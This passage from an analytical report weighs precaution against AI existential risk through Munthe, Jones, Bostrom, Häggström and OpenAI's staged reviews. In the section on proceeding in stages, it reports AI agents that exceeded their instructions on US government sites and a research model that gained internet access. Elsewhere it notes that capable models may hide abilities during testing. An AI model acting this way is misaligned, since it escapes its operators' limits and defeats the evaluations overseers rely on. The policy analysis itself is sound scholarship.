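He slightly prefers this solution because it can tolerate some arbitrariness. A theoretical standard has to identify what makes an option good enough, but practical limits only have to be placed well enough to serve their purpose. He also expects any theoretical standard to be controversial, and therefore hard to put into practice even if philosophers found one.

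But Munthe doesn't say where the limits should go, who should set them, or what people should do if the danger remains at an exit-point. He cites no studies of the two tendencies and trusts readers to recognize them from experience. It is also hard to tell whether a limit works "reasonably well" without some idea of how much protection is worth paying for. Spending limits of 0.01% and 10% of national income could both get people to start and to stop.

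### Diminishing returns and competing risks

Munthe's challenge assumes that the reason to spend more stays overwhelming however much people have already spent. Economists would normally expect that reason to weaken as spending rises, because people take the cheapest and most effective measures first. The economist Charles Jones (2025) applies this reasoning to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

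Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

In the model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk that arrives at the end of a period. If they spend x, the risk is:

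δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α is how effective the spending is. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% after ten years and spending can remove up to half of it. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Jones gives no value to future generations and assumes that AI development goes ahead.

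Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Changing one assumption at a time gives different results:

| Assumption changed | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
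| One future population as large as today's counts too | 29.5% |

These sums are huge but limited, because each additional year's GDP buys a smaller reduction in risk. The first lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, the second by only 0.125, and so on. Each further cut in consumption also hurts people more than the last. Over ten years, the baseline spending adds up to about 1.6 years' GDP, which removes two-thirds of the removable risk and leaves a total risk of 0.67%. Beyond that, the extra safety isn't worth what people would give up for it.

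Munthe's extra weight for harms doesn't change this. Counting the harm double has the same effect in Jones's equation as doubling the initial risk, so it raises the best share from 15.8% to 23.2%.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including initial risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce. It is also zero when the risk is 0.1% and the other assumptions stay at their baseline values. A possible catastrophe therefore doesn't automatically justify any spending, let alone unlimited spending.

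The result changes if we count future generations the way Bostrom does. Jones considers only one future population the size of today's. If we solve the same equation for ten such populations, the best share to spend rises to about 49%, and for a hundred, to about 68%. For Bostrom's 10¹⁶ people it is about 99%, and even a one-in-a-billion risk would justify some spending. So diminishing returns do limit spending, but on Bostrom's figures the limit is so close to everything that Munthe's black hole is a fair description.

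The best share to spend depends heavily on how quickly the returns diminish. If a year's GDP could eliminate 99% of the removable risk, the best share with 10¹⁶ future people would fall from 99% to about 38%. The equation also doesn't account for the fact that people can't live on 1% of their income. A starving society could not maintain its defenses against AI or anything else, so even someone who cared only about preventing extinction would spend well under 99%.

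Competing risks also limit spending, though mainly on any one danger. Suppose AI and engineered pandemics pose equal risks that are equally easy to reduce. Once people have spent a large sum on reducing AI risk, the next dollar does more good against pandemics, so they should divide the money. This answers Munthe's claim that each risk would take everything. Surviving AI is also a little less valuable because something else may kill everyone later. Jones allows for this by discounting the future more heavily, but expects the effect to be small if the other risks are small.

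The weakest part of the model is its estimate of what money can achieve. Jones's figures for how much AI risk a year's GDP would remove are assumptions, since nobody has measured this. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the more speculative a project is, the further its value will predictably fall short of the best estimate. This is a reason to spend less than the model recommends on unproven measures, but it doesn't settle Munthe's question about how much to spend on finding out what works.

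### Whether the comparison fits AI

In 2015 Munthe wrote that "real" AI might never appear, and Häggström acknowledged in his book that most experts thought a runaway growth in machine intelligence was unrealistic. Häggström added in a later comment that most of those experts had never thought seriously about it. The comparison with Pascal's wager was somewhat plausible at that time.

Researchers' estimates now make the comparison to Pascal's wager much less plausible. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and reported the results in 2024. According to Jones, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the mean was above 10%. People buy insurance against much less likely events. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that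 worries about Pascal's wager are unlikely to apply to risks of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. It adds that even people who put the risk at 1 in 1,000 are wrong to think that working on it means falling for the wager.

A critic can reply that these numbers are unreliable because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count, the answers varied with the wording of the question, and expertise in building AI isn't expertise in forecasting. These are good reasons to distrust the difference between 5% and 10%, but they give little reason to treat the risk as negligible, since putting it below one in a million is also a forecast, and a much more confident one.

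Another reply is that even if a catastrophe is likely, the chance that one's own contribution prevents it may be tiny. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour imagines a mugger who uses research on existential risk to persuade someone committed to maximizing expected value to hand over money. The victim agrees because humanity's long-term potential is so valuable that even a minute chance of protecting it seems worth the money.

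This is a real problem for a donor relying on 10¹⁶ future lives, but less of one for a government. In Jones's baseline case, the whole program lowers the risk of extinction by a third of a percentage point, or about 1 in 300, and each American's share of that reduction is around 1 in 100 billion. One taxpayer's contribution to flood defenses or vaccination programs also almost never makes the difference, but people don't generally regard paying for them as a form of Pascal's wager.

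The high estimates also make the question of a limit on spending more pressing. If a 5% risk fell entirely within the next ten years, a stronger claim than the surveyed researchers made, the recommended spending under Jones's equation would be about a third of GDP each year, even counting only people already alive.

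## Whether to halt, delay or continue AI development

Jones assumes that AI development goes ahead and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. But people could also stop building more capable systems, or build them later. Munthe's slides from about 2015 say only a little about this choice. He lists better collective decision-making and wealth for all among AI's possible gains, and the undermining of civilizations and a machine takeover among its possible harms. Since halting a technology, or weakening it with safety restrictions, can itself be an extreme risk, he concludes that the reasons to halt technological progress "may not be that demanding" beyond the reason to avoid unnecessary hazards. He adds that people may still have reason to hold back until they have dealt with better understood problems that need the same resources, and that the weight of evil may strengthen this reason.

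These remarks don't include advice on what a government or company should do about AI now. Others have since argued for halting until someone shows that AI is safe, for continuing because delay leads to deaths, and for proceeding in stages.

### The case for halting

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, but Congress has not passed it. According to *Bernie Sanders'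 "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a November 2026 article in the magazine *Reason*, the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) gives the moral argument for stopping. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, including the passenger's two closest relatives. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to decide whether to release GPT-5. Altman's decision could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it put eight billion people's lives at stake, and he had asked almost none of them for permission.

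The lack of a catastrophe after OpenAI released GPT-5 doesn't show that the release was safe, since 99 out of 100 of the taxi's jumps would also succeed. Häggström puts the current risk from AI development in double-digit percentages. He thinks that developers should have to demonstrate before deployment that the risk is small, and that their present tests can't do this. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, a capable model may hide its abilities during testing, and testers have to use the model before anyone knows that using it is safe. He wants the companies to stop, and expects that this will take strict regulation in the United States followed by binding international agreements.

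### The case for continuing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had long put preventing extinction first, makes the most developed argument on the other side. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide whether to have a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might find cures for most of what kills them.

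Bostrom assumes that people alive today will live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching it kills everyone, then launching it now gives people a longer expected life than never launching it when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

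This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

People could also launch it later, so Bostrom calculates how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates without and with superintelligence. The best waiting time is:

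t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

In most of the cases Bostrom considers, the best delay is less than ten years. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20% and about nine years when it starts at 50%. Waiting is less worthwhile when research is slow, because people die in the meantime for little extra safety. When research is fast, further waiting soon becomes unnecessary.

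The formula probably makes these delays too short. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, which means 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is less than 0.8% of the world's population a year. His figure is higher because he spreads deaths evenly over time, while most people alive today won't die for decades. At 0.8%, the eight-month delay becomes about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, because death rates would rise as today's population aged. Bostrom's versions in which superintelligence also makes life much better favor an earlier launch too. Still, the result is very sensitive to the assumption that deaths are spread evenly.

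Bostrom suggests moving quickly until superintelligence is within reach and then being ready to pause. Researchers would learn the most at that stage because they could study the actual system, and he expects the best pause to last months or a few years. He does not endorse a policy, and he counts only people who are alive now. He acknowledges that if future generations count, even a very long delay can be best. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves these generations out and does not discuss consent. He would require a solid majority of the world's people to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

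### The case for proceeding in stages

OpenAI has tried a middle course between halting AI development and continuing it unchanged. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in late September 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains these models without live internet access and reviews each one before staff can use it and again before release.

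The company had also found that its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. In one case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again. Days later it delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more persistent in completing tasks, but the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

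OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a more formal standard. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in such industries. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

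The advantage of this approach is that each stop responds to a specific danger, researchers learn from real systems, and people can keep using the models already released. Its weakness is that OpenAI profits from going ahead and also decides when it is confident enough to do so.

### What a delay costs and what it buys

Munthe has not applied his theory to these proposals, so the application here is this report's own. The price of a delay includes the direct expense of inspectors and idle computers, as well as new risks, several of which Bostrom lists. Development may move to less careful companies or secret military programs. Computers may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances more abruptly afterwards. A temporary pause may also become permanent.

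The price of precaution also includes the benefits lost through delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, 62 million people die in a year, but only the deaths that superintelligence would have prevented count toward that price. Suppose, very generously, that a successful launch would immediately end all death. Slightly less than 0.8% of the world's population would then die because of a year's delay. If we count only lives, and only those of people alive today, the delay is worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points, which is less than a tenth of a 10% risk.

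A year of research may not achieve this. If Häggström is right that tests can't show a model is safe, a short pause for testing would help little. But developers also couldn't meet his demand for proof, so the halt would never end. He points out that testers must use a model before they know it is safe, which is the same regress that Harris and Holm found in field trials of modified crops.

Munthe's theory avoids the regress because it treats both safety and evidence as matters of degree. Researchers can study a model inside an isolated computer system, much as they can study a crop in a greenhouse, and accept the smaller risk. OpenAI's pause shows that the isolation can fail, so this smaller risk also needs justification.

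### Whether existing AI is good enough

The taxi and the operation lead to opposite conclusions largely because the alternatives differ. The passenger can wait five minutes for the bridge to close, which is good enough. The patient has no good-enough alternative and will soon die without surgery. Under relative progressiveness, the same risk is therefore harder to justify in the taxi than in the hospital. Likewise, whether to build more capable AI depends on whether people already have a good-enough alternative.

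The invented technology from the discussion of Munthe's theory, which had a 90% chance of a benefit of 100 and a 10% chance of a harm of 500, can show how much this matters. Suppose the technology is superintelligence, delaying it reduces the benefit to 90, and keeping existing AI without building anything more capable is worth 30. Harms get a weight of 2 if existing AI is good enough, and a weight of 1 otherwise.

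| Option | Value if existing AI is not good enough | Value if existing AI is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 40 | −10 |
| Delay, and research cuts the risk to 6% | 55 | 25 |
| Delay, and research achieves nothing | 31 | −19 |
| Keep existing AI | 30 | 30 |

If existing AI is not good enough, people should delay if research will cut the risk and build now if it won't. If existing AI is good enough, they should keep it whether or not research will cut the risk. But this doesn't support a permanent ban, because research might cut the risk further. If it cut the risk to 3%, delaying and then building would be worth 57 even at the higher weight.

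Whether existing AI is good enough depends on the problem people want to solve. It may well be good enough for office work and programming, where the main gain from the next model may be its developer's market share. It is not good enough for somebody with an incurable disease, but an option nobody has adopted yet might be, such as specialized AI that speeds up medical research without the abilities that make superintelligence dangerous. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for aging would justify waiting considerably longer.

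The best launch date also depends on how much people would gain from living for centuries. If a life is full at about 70 and further years add little, Bostrom says, the best date would be significantly later. He rejects that view because he thinks ill health, not age itself, makes the later years less attractive. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study supports his view that old people want to go on living, but it provides little evidence about what life would be worth after several centuries.

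If all 1,400 years count in full, Munthe's weight of evil barely changes Bostrom's limit on acceptable risk. Giving the lost 40 years double weight lowers it from 97% to 94%. Lowering it to 10% would take a weight of about 300, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that harms matter somewhat more than benefits. Someone who finds it absurd to accept a 90% risk of extinction therefore has to reject something else, such as the value of the extra centuries, the assumption that superintelligence would provide them, or the exclusion of future generations.

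### Bans, moratoria and reviews

Munthe's *Precaution and Ethics* (2017), the report for the Swiss committee, sets out a model for regulating biotechnology that helps classify the proposals for AI. Regulators review a technology if ignorance about it is great enough, or if its possible harms are likely or serious enough. They can ban it, approve it for a limited time, approve it with safety barriers and inspections, or impose a moratorium and require more research. The moratorium must allow the research needed to end it, and regulators must review the delay itself like any other option.

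Regulators can also act against a whole class of technologies. Munthe thinks drastic knowledge gaps usually justify a moratorium, and that a permanent ban needs evidence of very serious risks with little or no compensating benefit. Even then, new knowledge may reopen the question.

Under this model, the Statement on Superintelligence counts as a call for a moratorium. It includes a standard of proof and a way to end the prohibition, so it is not naive precaution. But its standard, scientific consensus, may be much higher than the one drug regulators use, and it includes no date for reviewing whether the delay is still worth the benefits lost by waiting. Häggström isn't a naive precautionist either, because he accepts that some risks are too small to matter and bases his argument on one he considers large. However, he doesn't say how small that risk would have to become to stop mattering.

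Sanders and Casar's bill combines a ban with a pause, and these need different justifications. Ignorance about advanced AI could justify the pause, but a permanent ban on superintelligence is harder to justify under Munthe's model because the possible benefits are so large. A halt is easiest to defend if people can keep using existing AI, and the bill would remove that option if it also covers AI already in use, as the *Reason* article contends.

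The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want an indefinite global ban that includes research into better algorithms. They regard disaster as almost certain, so they aren't arguing from a mere possibility. Munthe allows a ban on basic research, as an exception, if even the research can't be made safe enough, and this could apply here. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about the danger, a ban on research would make it harder to find that out.

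Like the reviews Munthe describes, OpenAI's reviews involve conditions and repeated checks, but no regulator carries them out. Such a review is precautionary only if the reviewer is willing to refuse approval. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that OpenAI is willing to do so, at least temporarily.

### Adding up separate risks

Reviewing one model at a time has another problem, which Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, discusses in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. She uses Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative AI risks. A decisive risk is an abrupt catastrophe that somebody with central control can bring about, as in a nuclear war. An accumulative risk grows as many AI systems gradually weaken connected institutions until a shock brings them down, as in a financial crisis.

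Vredenburgh argues that the precautionary principle faces the same difficulty with decisive risks, even though it may seem to suit them better because there is a particular dangerous system to ban. Each decision to build a slightly better model adds very little risk and brings clear benefits, so the principle permits or even favors it. If decision-makers consider all these decisions together, the total risk may be high enough to call for caution. The principle doesn't determine whether to assess the decisions one at a time or together.

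The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction in return for what AI could offer. Häggström points out that if every developer accepted that risk for each new model, humanity would have less than a 50% chance of surviving 35 releases.

Munthe's model answers part of Vredenburgh's objection. He says that reviewers should assess all the uses likely to follow an approval, and he regards precaution as a quality of whole policies. He points out that drug regulators approve each antibiotic separately and so overlook the resistance caused by the combined effect of antibiotics in the environment. For AI, this suggests limiting the total risk from all developers over some period, with each new model using up part of that limit. Someone would still have to choose the period, and nobody can measure the risk of a single release well enough to track the total exactly.

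A halt on more capable models would also do little about accumulative risk, since existing AI could keep spreading through banks, armies and governments. Vredenburgh recommends addressing this kind of risk by monitoring whole systems and testing how well they withstand shocks, as central banks have done with stress tests since the financial crisis.

### Who bears the risk and who holds back

Unlike a heart patient, who takes a risk with their own life, an AI developer imposes one on everybody. Munthe's comparison of harms and benefits leaves fairness aside, but fairness matters here because people's interests differ. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch, while the young and comfortable can more easily wait. Giving priority to the worst off would therefore shorten the delay. This is a serious argument against assuming that caution protects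 the vulnerable, but it doesn't give a company the right to decide on their behalf. Häggström concedes that giving each person a veto would prohibit almost any large project, so he asks for majority consent. A majority could still outvote the people with the most to lose from a launch or from a delay.

Even a developer who accepts all this may doubt that holding back would help. Suppose one company pauses for a year and a rival builds the same system in the meantime. The world loses few benefits from the pause but also gains little safety, and the total risk may rise if the rival is less careful. Bostrom thinks a pause by the leading developer has fewer side effects than a government ban, since it ends on its own when competitors catch up. But he puts the current lead at only a few months. An international agreement could last longer, though it would need inspections to stop secret development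 and might be hard to end.

Munthe reaches a similar conclusion about biotechnology, where the main dangers come from worldwide use and require a global solution. The prospects for a global solution on AI are mixed. President Donald Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but then said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. Häggström replies to this kind of argument by saying that Chinese leaders are probably no more eager than American ones to destroy the world. That is a good reason to think an agreement is possible, but it doesn't show that either country would make the world safer by stopping alone.
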